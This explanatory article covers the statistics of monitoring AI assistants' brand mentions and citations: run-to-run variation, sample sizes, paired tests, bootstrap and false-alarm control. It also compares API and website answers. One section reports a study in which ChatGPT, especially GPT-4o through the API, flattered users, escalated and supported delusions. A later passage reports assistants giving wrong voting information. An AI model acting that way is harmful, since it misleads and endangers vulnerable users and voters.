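Matching an entire list is a very strict test. If ten brands each appear in 70% of answers, independently of one another, two answers agree about any one brand (both name it or both leave it out) with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. They agree about all ten with probability 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. The lists would hardly ever match, even though every brand's mention rate was stable.

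Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. ChatGPT named the cancer hospital City of Hope in 69 of 71 answers, and Google named the marketing agency SmartSites in 85 of 95. On average, the three most frequent names for a prompt each appeared in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's. Results varied widely between questions. The most frequently named men's fashion account appeared in fewer than half of the answers to its prompt. The assistants named only nine of the 11 places to buy a Volvo in Los Angeles, but more than 200 science-fiction novels. Fishkin observes that consistency depended more on the subject than on the assistant.

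City of Hope came first in only a third of the answers that made it look dominant. Fishkin concludes from results like this that position is random, and that a brand in twelfth place should count the same as one in first. He had expected to find mention rates random too, but a second test helped change his mind.

In that test, about 140 people each wrote their own prompt asking for headphones as a gift for a relative who travels a lot. The prompts had little in common, with the average pair scoring 0.081 on a scale where two phrases with the same meaning score 1. Fishkin compares this to the similarity between kung pao chicken and peanut butter. Gumshoe then ran each of the 142 prompts once through each of seven families of models, for a total of 994 runs. The brands appeared about as often as they would if someone had run any one of the prompts a hundred times, although Fishkin had taken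 the low similarity score as proof that tracking was hopeless. His explanation is that the models respond to the intention behind a question and largely ignore the phrasing.

If that is right, someone monitoring with a fixed set of prompts can learn something about the answers people get when they word their questions differently. But the evidence is thin. Fishkin calls himself a statistics amateur, and he judged the match himself from charts made by a company that sells tracking. SparkToro also has more of a stake in tracking than he says, because the night before the talk it launched a feature that suggests prompts for customers to track. Headphones are also an easy case, since perhaps 25 products ever came up. When the pair repeated the test with design agencies for a coffee shop, the mention rates were far lower, as one would expect with thousands of agencies to choose from. Fishkin says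 they still resembled the results from Gumshoe's own prompts.

The main experiment is also an imperfect measure of chance. The volunteers lived in different places, presumably used their own accounts, and sent in answers over several weeks, so some of the differences between their lists may reflect memory, location or changes to the assistants.

### Sixty thousand answers in three days

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues removed most of these differences. They took 150 prompts from two public collections, WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) and GEO-Bench (a research set of search-style questions), and wrote another 50 themselves. The 200 prompts, in English and German, covered facts, health, science, local questions and products. Software submitted each one to the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity without logging in, with the location set to either Germany or the United States.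 It ran every combination 50 times, usually within three to seven minutes, which left little time for the world or the product to change.

A language model extracted the list of items from each answer. Two people checked 180 of these lists against the original text. They found no mistakes in the first item and mistakes in about 1% of the full lists.

The table shows the average agreement between two answers from the same cell. The version of rank-biased overlap used here gives identical lists a score of 1 and sets *p* = 0.7, which puts more weight on the top of the list than 0.9 does.

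| Assistant | Jaccard similarity | Rank-biased overlap | Same first item | Cells in which the first item ever changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.73 | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.68 | 66% | 74% |
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 0.67 | 66% | 81% |
| **All** | **0.60** | **0.69** | **68%** | **74%** |

Two answers to the same question began with different items 32% of the time. In about 40% of those pairs, both lists contained both first items but ranked them differently. In another 23%, neither list contained the item that the other put first. Among pairs of answers with exactly the same items, 22% had them in a different order and 8% began with a different one.

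First place seems less random than Fishkin thinks. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues call the item that most often comes first in a cell its leader, and measure its lead over the runner-up in percentage points. In the ten runs of the shoe question from earlier, Bexley came first five times and Arden and Corrin twice each, so Bexley leads by 30 points. Of the 1,033 cells the team tested this way, 731 had a clear lead (40 points or more) and only 88 had a close one (10 points or less).

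So first place is usually informative. Eight runs, the upper end of what Schulte and colleagues suggest for measuring brand mentions, almost always identify a clear leader. When the lead is close, eight runs identify the right item only 51% of the time, and 25 runs only 60%, because the expected lead is so small. If Arden comes first in 35% of answers and Bexley in 30%, Arden's expected lead after eight runs is less than half an answer.

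Fishkin's claim may still be closer to the truth for the questions that marketers care about. Only a fifth of the prompts in *Ask Again* were about products, and many of the others had fairly objective answers, such as the main crops grown in the United States. Objective prompts scored about 0.22 higher on rank-biased overlap than subjective ones. "Best running shoes" is a highly subjective question, so the share of such prompts with a clear leader could well be below seven in ten. But "random" overstates the variation, because eight runs can usually settle the measurement.

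The team also looked for what caused the answers to vary. Routing between models does not seem to have mattered much for these anonymous visitors. Of ChatGPT's records, 19,996 carried one model's label and four carried that of its slower "thinking" version. Gemini's labels varied a little more, but the answers did not differ consistently with the label. However, a provider could be running experiments that the labels don't show. Answers given a few minutes apart were no less alike than answers given a few seconds apart.

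Differences in search explained a little of the disagreement between answers. ChatGPT nearly always varied its search wording. It used a single query throughout in only two of its 400 cells, compared with 298 for Perplexity. Answers that came from the same query were more alike, by 0.06 on ChatGPT and 0.12 on Perplexity. But even when two ChatGPT answers shared both the query and the cited websites, their overlap averaged 0.82, well short of 1. Much of the disagreement presumably arises as the model writes, although the team warns that the visible queries and sources are incomplete and that it cannot separate the causes from outside the systems.

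### Switching the assistant or the question

Many trackers combine several assistants into one figure. To see how far the assistants are interchangeable, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues computed a penalty for switching from assistant A to assistant B on the same prompt:

penalty = (similarity within A + similarity within B) / 2 − similarity between A and B

On average, two answers from the same assistant had a rank-biased overlap of 0.69, and two answers from different assistants had an overlap of 0.51. The difference, 0.18, is the penalty for switching assistants, which would be zero if switching were no different from asking the same assistant again. The penalty was positive in 94% of comparisons. It was 0.23 for the quarter of prompts with the least predictable answers and about 0.10 for the quarter with the most predictable answers.

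An assistant can answer a prompt the same way every time and still contradict another assistant. One prompt asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their answers. Perplexity never mentioned Kambala and named the same three other sports in all 100 of its answers. Of the 200 prompts tested, 14 had one assistant that put an item first at least 80% of the time and another that never listed it. For a company in Kambala's position, an average across the three assistants would not describe any of them.

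Changing the country mattered much less, with an average penalty of 0.03 on ChatGPT, 0.04 on Gemini and below 0.01 on Perplexity. But for about one prompt in six, the penalty exceeded 0.10 on at least one assistant. A monitor that covers several countries therefore has to check which questions are sensitive to location.

Stability depended mostly on the question asked. Differences between prompts accounted for 69% of the variance in how consistent each cell's answers were, compared with 3% for topics and about 1% for assistants. Grouping the cells at random would give prompts about 17%. The low figure for assistants is compatible with the penalty for switching between them, because the three assistants are about equally consistent but give different answers.

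It is hard to tell in advance which prompts will be stable, so a monitor has to run each one several times to find out. Topic, language, length, source and all the other features the team coded explained only about a fifth of the differences. This also limits what the headphone test can show, because Gumshoe pooled the answers to 142 prompts, and a pooled mention rate can be steady even when the results for individual prompts vary widely.

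Who wrote the prompt did matter. Prompts that the researchers wrote were 0.13 more stable than those from WildChat and 0.15 more stable than those from GEO-Bench. Tidy questions from a marketing department may therefore make an assistant look more consistent than it is for the public. Nobody has shown whether the same is true of prompts that a model writes, such as Ranqo's.

### Answers that flip between yes and no

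Monitors also record answers that aren't lists. Someone tracking a politician, for example, may want to know whether an assistant answers yes or no to a factual question. Kirsten and colleagues selected questions from WildChat that allow only a positive, negative or mixed answer, and asked each one three times, with the repeats five minutes and 24 hours after the first. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, first answered no, which is correct, and five minutes later answered yes.

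The table gives the share of questions on which the verdict changed from the original answer.

| System | Temperature zero, 5 minutes | Temperature zero, 24 hours | Default, 5 minutes | Default, 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with optional search | 9% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-4o Search | 16% | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Gemini | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| AI Overviews | 17% | 16% | 11% | 17% |
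| Perplexity Sonar | 27% | 28% | 27% | 24% |

In most rows, waiting a day produced hardly more flips than waiting five minutes, so most flips must be due to chance and not to news or updates. The effect of temperature is less clear. GPT-4o Search and AI Overviews have no temperature control, so their left and right columns show the same test done twice. For AI Overviews at five minutes, the two attempts gave 17% and 11%, which suggests that Gemini's difference between 15% and 20% may be noise as well. The evidence for a temperature effect is stronger for GPT-4o with optional search, whose flips doubled at five minutes and nearly doubled at 24 hours.

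That system also searched the least, consulting on average less than one web page per question. Sonar consulted about 14 and changed its verdicts most often. This fits the idea that retrieval adds variation that lowering the temperature cannot remove, though Sonar differs from GPT-4o in many other ways and its default temperature of 0.2 is already close to zero. A language model labelled the verdicts, so some of the changes may be labelling errors.

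Many of these questions may also lack a settled answer. All ten of Google's ordinary results agreed in only 16% of cases. A results page lets the reader see that sources disagree, but an assistant often has to choose one answer. If it chooses a different one the next time, a monitor that asks the question once a day would record a change of opinion.

### Which figures hold steady

A brand that dominates its category will appear in almost any answer. If a brand's mention rate is *m*, the probability that only one of two answers mentions it is 2*m*(1 − *m*). That is about 5% for City of Hope on ChatGPT and 48% for Arden, which has a mention rate of 60%. Arden's rate can still be stable over many runs. Fishkin says that brand frequencies in Gumshoe's repeated runs did not move much from hour to hour or day to day.

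The general content of answers also lasts. Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries in the summer of 2025 and again about two months later. The answers covered a similar share of the relevant topics both times, even where their sources had largely changed.

Exact order rarely stays the same across runs. In *Ask Again*, only 65 of 1,200 cells returned the same list every time. A tracker that collects one answer a day and reports "Arden moved from third to second" is mostly reporting chance. First place is worth recording as a frequency. "Arden came first in 35% of answers and Bexley in 30%" is informative even when the two are close, but naming either one as the leader is not.

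Cited pages change fastest. Over the two months, the links in AI Overviews had a Jaccard similarity of 18%, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results. At those rates, two answers with eight links each would share two or three, while two pages of ten ordinary results would share about six. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a comparison covering 14,212 queries, likewise found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less stable across runs than ordinary search, and more sensitive to small edits in the question and to the type of device.

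Kirsten and colleagues collected only one answer per query on each occasion, so the 18% combines two months of real change with the variation that any rerun would show. *Ask Again* found that this variation alone is large. The websites cited in two answers minutes apart had a similarity of only 0.38 on Gemini and 0.54 on ChatGPT, compared with 0.85 for the sources shown on Perplexity. If Arden's website disappears from the links overnight, its marketers should first repeat the query.

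## The statistics of telling a change from chance

Arden, the invented shoe brand, appeared in six of ten answers to one question. Its 60% is only an estimate of the probability that the assistant names Arden when someone asks, and ten more answers would probably give a different figure. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the truth. For *n* independent answers and a true mention rate *p*:

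standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true rate is 50%, the standard error with seven answers is √(0.25 / 7), or about 0.19. Roughly 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so an estimate from seven answers could easily fall anywhere from 13% to 87%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

The formula is unreliable in small samples. If all ten answers named Arden, the estimated standard error would be zero, as if the eleventh were certain to name it too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using intervals like this one, based on the central limit theorem, for samples smaller than a few hundred. The Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples, gives 72% to 100% for ten mentions in ten answers and 31% to 83% for Arden's actual six.

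### How many answers it takes to see a change

Suppose Arden's marketers want to know whether its mention rate has risen from 40% to 50%. They first choose how often they are willing to be wrong. Testing at the 5% level means that they will see a change 5% of the time when there is none. A power of 80% means that they will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The number of answers they need in each period is approximately:

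n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384, and a slightly more exact version gives 388. Arden therefore needs about 390 independent answers before the change and 390 after it. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation.

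Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% would take about 97 answers per period, but detecting a rise to 45% would take about 1,530. With 20 answers per period, Arden would have roughly a 10% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 50%.

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) simulated a similar problem, comparing how many brands an assistant names in two sets of answers to one prompt. With five runs in each set, one standard test detected a large difference only 15 to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs. A large difference here means a Cliff's delta of 0.474, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as a mention equals a change of 47 percentage points, more than few brands will see in a week. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which uses the method in a commercial product.

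### Many answers to a few prompts

These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Repeated answers to one prompt may be independent evidence about that prompt, but not about the topic as a whole.

Ranqo, for example, runs each prompt once a day on each assistant. By Kumar's figures, a brand with 50 prompts would collect about 1,500 answers a month from ChatGPT alone. But if ChatGPT never names Arden when asked about shoes for flat feet, running that prompt 29 more times adds almost no information about how Arden does on other questions.

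The design effect is the factor by which this kind of clustering increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. ρ is 0 if every prompt has the same mention rate, and 1 if some prompts always produce Arden's name and the others never do. With 30 answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 1,500 answers give as much information as about 155 independent ones. Spreading the same 1,500 answers over 300 prompts, five per prompt, would reduce the design effect to 2.2 and make them equivalent to about 680 independent answers.

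The true ρ may be much higher. Żatuchin reanalysed answers to 250 questions that the research group had put to three systems five times each. About 84% of the variance in the number of tracked brands per answer lay between combinations of system and question. If ρ were 0.84, Ranqo's 1,500 answers would carry as much information as about 59 independent ones, hardly more than the number of prompts. For five versions of a single question about gifts, however, the share was only 7%. The number of brands in an answer is also a different measure from whether one brand appears, so a monitor has to estimate ρ from its own records. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, shows how a statistical model can separate such sources of variance.

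Rewording a question can change which brands an assistant recommends more than repeating the question does. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), recommended brands had a Jaccard similarity of 0.50 to 0.61 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.13 to 0.29 when the wording changed. This does not contradict SparkToro's headphone test, which pooled 142 prompts, but someone who tracks only one prompt cannot treat a brand's mention rate for that prompt as its rate for the topic.

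### Asking the same prompts on both dates

Differences between prompts are much less of a problem when the aim is to detect a change. The example below uses invented mention rates for Arden on five prompts, each based on so many runs that chance hardly affects it.

| Prompt about | March | April | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginners | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| Flat feet | 70% | 62% | −8 |
| Trail running | 50% | 38% | −12 |
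| Marathons | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Carbon plates | 10% | 0% | −10 |
| **Average** | **50%** | **40%** | **−10** |

If the April figures came from a different set of five prompts, the drop could easily be due to the choice of prompts, because the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 20 points. When the prompts are the same, the monitor can subtract the March figure from the April figure in each row. The changes are all between −8 and −12, and the standard error of their average is about 0.6 points.

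This is a paired comparison. With ordinary numbers of runs, each rate also contains chance variation. Pairing doesn't remove this variation, but repeated runs reduce it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that, when comparing models, the right analysis can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired analysis can.

When a single fixed prompt is repeated each week, its wording can't explain movement in the answers, because the wording stays the same. *Paraphrase Brittleness* therefore goes too far in concluding that nobody can attribute such movement to a change in the model or the content, on the grounds that the choice of prompt has a larger effect than either. The movement may, however, be limited to that wording.

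A paired result therefore holds only for the prompts in the set. To generalize to other running-shoe questions, the monitor has to treat its prompts as a sample and calculate the error from how much the changes differ between prompts. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) does this by resampling 250 queries, asked in February and again in September, to get intervals. But the research team wrote those queries, so the intervals apply to other queries the team might have written, which may not resemble what buyers ask.

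Pairing also doesn't always remove clustering. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured differences between pairs of models on a test with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within a subject was just 0.001, but with so many questions the median design effect was still 1.88. For one pair of models it was 31.5, because the gap between them was concentrated in particular subjects. Similarly, if an update changes only answers about trail-running shoes, ten prompts about trail running are not ten independent signs that Arden has lost ground.

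### Resampling the answers

The standard error formula works for a mention rate but not for share of voice, which is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both vary from answer to answer. The bootstrap can produce a confidence interval for almost any such figure by treating the collected answers as a stand-in for all the answers the assistant might have given.

Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, used it to study citation share, a website's share of all the links in a set of answers. Sielinski, who works for the company IQRush, sent 200 queries on each of three topics to Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI's SearchGPT. For one topic on one platform, the bootstrap works like this:

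1. Draw 200 answers at random from the 200 collected, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some answers will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the website's citation share in this new set.
3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

It is important to draw whole answers and not individual links, because links in the same answer are not independent of each other.

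In one SearchGPT sample on running gear, Tom's Guide had a citation share of about 9.5% (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6.0% (interval 4.0% to 8.0%). Because the intervals overlap, Sielinski concludes that a marketer can't be confident that Tom's Guide is ahead.

That is probably right, but checking whether the intervals overlap is too strict a test. If an assistant mentioned Arden in 100 of 250 answers one month and 125 of 250 the next, the two intervals would overlap even though the difference is significant at the 5% level. A better test is to subtract one share from the other in each of the 1,000 resamples and check whether the middle 95% of the differences include zero. If the two websites' shares vary independently, the published intervals imply a standard error of about 2 points for the difference, so the gap of 3.5 points is just short of significance.

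Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. When Sielinski later collected 25 samples at ten-minute intervals, Tom's Guide was SearchGPT's most cited source on running gear, with a share of roughly 9.4% to 12.5%.

The bootstrap also can't show variation that isn't in the sample. On the first of nine days, nationalgeographic.com received 3.2% of Gemini's links on bird feeders, with an interval of 2.4% to 4.2%, but its average over the nine days was 0.5%. Something presumably affected many answers on the first day at once, and resampling that day's answers could not show how unusual the day was. A monitor with several weeks of data can resample whole days as well.

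### The published run budgets

Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per prompt per day for tracking brands and eight for tracking sources. They report a standard error of 0.081 for seven runs, less than half the 0.19 calculated above. Their Appendix J contains enough detail to explain the difference.

Part of the difference arises because 0.19 applies to a brand with a mention rate of 50%, where answers vary most. Schulte and colleagues averaged over 1,216 series, each following one brand on one prompt and assistant, and many brands had rates closer to 0 or 100%. The average standard error for a single run was therefore 0.370, compared with 0.5 for a brand named half the time. Dividing 0.370 by √7 gives 0.140 for seven runs.

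The rest comes from reusing the same ten runs. The team repeatedly drew seven of the ten without replacement and measured how much the averages of these groups varied. Any two groups of seven share at least four runs, so their averages are more alike than the averages of seven fresh runs each would be. The correction for drawing *n* runs from *N* is √((N − n) / (N − 1)), which here is √(3/9), or 0.577. Multiplying 0.140 by 0.577 gives 0.081, the published figure.

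| Runs | Standard error reported | Fresh runs, average brand | Fresh runs, brand named half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.189 |
| 8 | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.177 |
| 15 | – | 0.096 | 0.129 |
| 25 | – | 0.074 | 0.100 |

Schulte and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are a lower bound and that fresh data would give somewhat higher errors at large numbers of runs. At seven runs, the error would be about 73% higher. Reaching a standard error of 0.10, the threshold behind their recommendation, takes about 14 fresh runs for the average brand and 25 for one named half the time. That is very close to the 15 to 25 repetitions that Metaxa and Engler recommend based on their preliminary research, so the two recommendations differ much less than they appear to.

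Żatuchin made a similar mistake and corrected it. The first version of *The Dice Roll Method* used samples drawn from ten runs to put the point of diminishing returns at seven. In the second version, Żatuchin notes that this method produces the same curve whatever the data, and also withdraws a set of fixed run counts because they were calculated from synthetic data.

Żatuchin instead recommends a pilot of about ten runs per prompt. To tell prompts apart reliably, the number of runs per prompt should be four times the variance within prompts divided by the variance between them. By this formula, one run was enough for the 250 varied questions, but the five versions of the gift question needed 56, with a lower bound of 19 and no upper bound. Detecting a change in the answers to a single prompt, which the formula doesn't cover, usually takes far more runs than telling prompts apart.

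Other purposes need different numbers of runs. *Ask Again* found that eight runs can identify a clear leader. To list the brands that an assistant mentions, *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) ran 50 questions 15 times on each of six systems. Depending on the system, ten runs typically recovered 93 to 95% of the organizations found across all 15 runs combined. Changing how the software extracted names lowered the bottom of that range to about 90%. Żatuchin does not propose a universal stopping rule, because nobody knows what a sixteenth run would have added.

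Sielinski suggests 40 to 50 queries for Gemini, about 100 for Perplexity and at least 150 for SearchGPT to get an interval five points wide on citation share. On SearchGPT, the interval sometimes narrowed and then widened again as more answers came in, so someone who stops as soon as it looks narrow will tend to overstate the result's precision. Sielinski advises fixing the number of queries in advance.

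Schulte and colleagues also recommend averaging over two to four weeks. In Appendix K, they take one answer a day for each of 1,726 brand series, average the answers over every possible window of a given length, and measure how much the averages vary. The standard error is 0.080 for 14 days and 0.033 for 28 days. But the series last only 40 to 46 days, so the longer windows overlap heavily. If the days were independent, the single-day standard error of 0.322 would fall to 0.061 over 28 days, not 0.033.

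Long windows are sensible for measuring a brand's usual level, but they are slow to show a change. If Arden disappeared from every answer overnight, its 28-day average would have fallen only halfway to zero after two weeks. Running a prompt seven times a day shortens the wait, because two weeks then yield 98 answers, about enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60% on that prompt.

### Shuffling the dates

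A permutation test asks how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the dates made no difference. In the earlier example, Arden appeared in six of ten answers one week and three of ten the next. Put all 20 answers in one pile, nine of which mention Arden, and deal them at random into two groups of ten. In about 37% of deals, the groups differ by three or more mentions. That figure is the p-value, and it gives little reason to think anything has changed. (The earlier estimate of one time in four did not fix the total number of mentions at nine, which rules out a difference of zero or two.)

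The shuffling has to match how the monitor collected its data. With several prompts, it should shuffle dates only within each prompt to keep the comparison paired. If answers from the same day tend to be similar, it should move whole days together. Very small samples can't produce a significant result. With three runs on each date, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs between the two dates, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 10%.

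Often nobody knows in advance when a change might have happened. Change-point detection searches for the date. Suppose a monitor runs a prompt ten times a day and finds Arden this many times over ten days:

6, 5, 7, 6, 6, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3

The software tries every place to split the series and compares the averages on either side, giving less weight to splits that leave only a few days on one side. The best split here comes after day five, when the average falls from 6 to 3. Because the software tried nine splits, it had nine chances to find a difference by luck. It therefore shuffles the order of the days many times, repeats the search each time, and compares the best split in the real series with the best split in each shuffled one. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles here produce a split as strong as the real one.

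To raise an alarm as soon as possible, a monitor can instead keep a running total, a method known as CUSUM. Each day it adds the shortfall from Arden's usual six mentions, minus an allowance of one, and never lets the total go below zero. The total stays at 0 for the first five days and then rises to 2, 3 and 5. An alarm set to go off above 4 would do so on day eight, the third day of the lower rate. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

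Comparing each day only with the day before makes gradual change easy to miss. For Gemini's sources on bird feeders, Sielinski found a rank correlation that averaged 0.87 between consecutive days but was only 0.69 between the first and last of the nine days. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same. A monitor should therefore also compare new answers with a fixed starting period.

### When hundreds of series are tested

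A company that tracks 50 prompts on five assistants for itself and one competitor has 500 series. If it tests each one every week at the 5% level, it will get about 25 alarms a week, or 1,300 a year, even when nothing has changed. They may arrive in clumps, because series from the same assistant can move together.

One remedy is to divide the 5% by 500 and raise an alarm only when a p-value is below 0.0001. This limits the chance of any false alarm in a week to at most 5%. Holm's procedure, a refinement, does the same with slightly more power. But detecting Arden's rise from 40% to 50% at that level takes about 1,100 answers per period instead of 390.

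The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the 500 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with its rank times 0.0001, so the limit is 0.0001 for the first and 0.001 for the tenth. It finds the last p-value within its limit and raises an alarm for that series and every series with a smaller p-value. Under common assumptions, this keeps the expected share of alarms that are false at or below 5%. *evalci* offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, not just the ones a user chooses to report.

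Collecting fresh answers also filters out most false alarms, since only about one in 25 would be significant again in a new sample. The new answers need to come quickly, because a real change may reverse within days and then look like a false alarm.

All these calculations assume that the test works. As a placebo check, Żatuchin ran a set of drift tests on politically neutral questions that another research team had put to ChatGPT 100 times each. One test flagged 142 of 180 cells because it badly underestimated the error when answers barely varied, which made trivial shifts look significant. Another test flagged none. Żatuchin now recommends either replacing the faulty test with a permutation test or fitting it across many cells.

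Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares two samples from the same unchanged model before looking for a change. These samples should show no difference. Kaplan also resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases, and states how large a change the test could have missed. That last figure matters when a monitor reports "no change". If Arden goes from 40 mentions in 100 answers to 42, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 16.

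In an early run of Kaplan's experiment, the overall score did not change although two of its seven components did. A small shift in every series can also be too weak to trigger any individual alarm but show up clearly in the average, so it makes sense to test both the average and the individual series.

### A procedure for a small monitor

1. Decide what the monitor is for and the smallest change that would matter. Calculate the number of answers needed, including the design effect if the conclusion is about a whole topic.
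2. Write many different prompts if the topic matters, or run a few prompts many times if those particular questions matter. Then keep the prompts, the settings and the scorer fixed.
3. Collect two samples close together and run the planned test on them. If it raises alarms in much more than 5% of series, fix the test.
4. On each later date, run every prompt the same number of times. Do not stop early because the result looks clear.
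5. Subtract the old rate from the new one for each prompt. Bootstrap the prompts to get an interval for the topic, or the runs within each prompt to get one for this prompt set.
6. Get p-values from a permutation test, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to all the series tested, including the uninteresting ones.
7. Collect fresh answers for every remaining alarm the same day, before looking for a cause.
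8. Report the interval along with the number of prompts and runs, even if nothing seems to have changed.

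## Whether the recorded answers match what users see

Even when a change in the recorded answers is statistically sound, customers may never receive those answers. Most monitors send short questions through the API or from an account with no history. A customer looking for running shoes may pay for a better model, write in Spanish, or ask about them in the tenth message of a conversation about knee pain.

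### The same prompts through the API and in the chat window

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the first direct comparisons between ChatGPT's website and its API. The study examined how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, not what it says about companies. The researchers took 14 opening messages and had another model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into the website by hand, using paid accounts. Software ran conversations from the same openings through API models that OpenAI says match those on the website.

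Two people graded every ChatGPT reply. They marked flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions as negative, and behaviours such as pushing back or suggesting outside help as positive. They scored each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

| Model | Access | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
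| GPT-4o | website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5 | website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API. For GPT-5, the difference in negative behaviour could easily be due to chance, with 14 conversations on each side.

The gap between API and website matters even to someone who only compares dates, because it changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Positive behaviour rose about seventeenfold through the API but only by about a third on the website, where the rise could be chance. Someone monitoring the API would have correctly concluded that ChatGPT improved but greatly overestimated how much of the improvement users saw.

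In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gap between website and API answers is ordinary run-to-run variation. They put 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant, both through the API and on the website without logging in. In each case they asked every question three times with web search and three times without, collecting 4,812 answers in total.

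With search on, two answers to the same bias question disagreed 12.8% of the time when both came from the API, 14.3% when both came from the website, and 16.3% when one came from each. In all four comparisons, answers from different access methods disagreed more often than repeated answers from the less consistent method, but only by two or three percentage points.

The cited sources differed far more than the answers did. After three runs on each, the website and the API shared only 4% of their cited web pages. Without search, 39% of the API's replies to the safety questions contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% on the website. Multiple-choice scores mostly don't reflect this difference, but a monitor that scores tone has less text to analyze when replies are short.

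In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to what companies track. They submitted 117 product questions written by real users to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites from Dutch internet addresses. Their software sent the same question to the API as soon as each answer arrived, typically within a fifth of a second. They did this three times for each question. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the websites cited in two answers.

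| Comparison | ChatGPT | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two answers from the website | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| Two answers from the API | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| One from the website, one from the API | 12.0% | 14.8% |

The 12.0% overlap between the API and the ChatGPT website looks less striking given that asking the website again produced an overlap of only 26.0%. It is also more than twice the 5.4% overlap between the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, so the API does resemble ChatGPT, though not closely.

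The APIs also favored different kinds of sources than the websites did. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often than its website did, and technology publishers such as TechRadar less often. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to show YouTube as a source, and 29 points more likely to show Reddit. If Arden's marketers relied on Gemini's API to decide where to seek coverage, they might spend their budget on videos that the website's users rarely see cited.

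The team doesn't claim that the access method caused these differences. ChatGPT's website doesn't show logged-out visitors which model they are using. When asked, ChatGPT named GPT-5.6 Luna, the model the team used through the API, but a model's answer is weak evidence of which model it is.

The team also compared only the sources across the two routes, not the products recommended, so the study doesn't show how much a brand's mention rate would differ. Encarnación and colleagues' results give some reason to expect names to differ less than links. A monitor that uses the API can check this by running its own prompts through both routes for a couple of weeks and comparing the two mention rates with the same test it would use to compare two dates. It has to repeat the check from time to time because the gap can change.

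### The dispute over the midterm test

This technical question became a public argument just before the US midterms. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported interim results from a test that the nonprofit had commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. By late October the testers had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

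Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's NPR story, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson objected that the testers had done part of their research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable.

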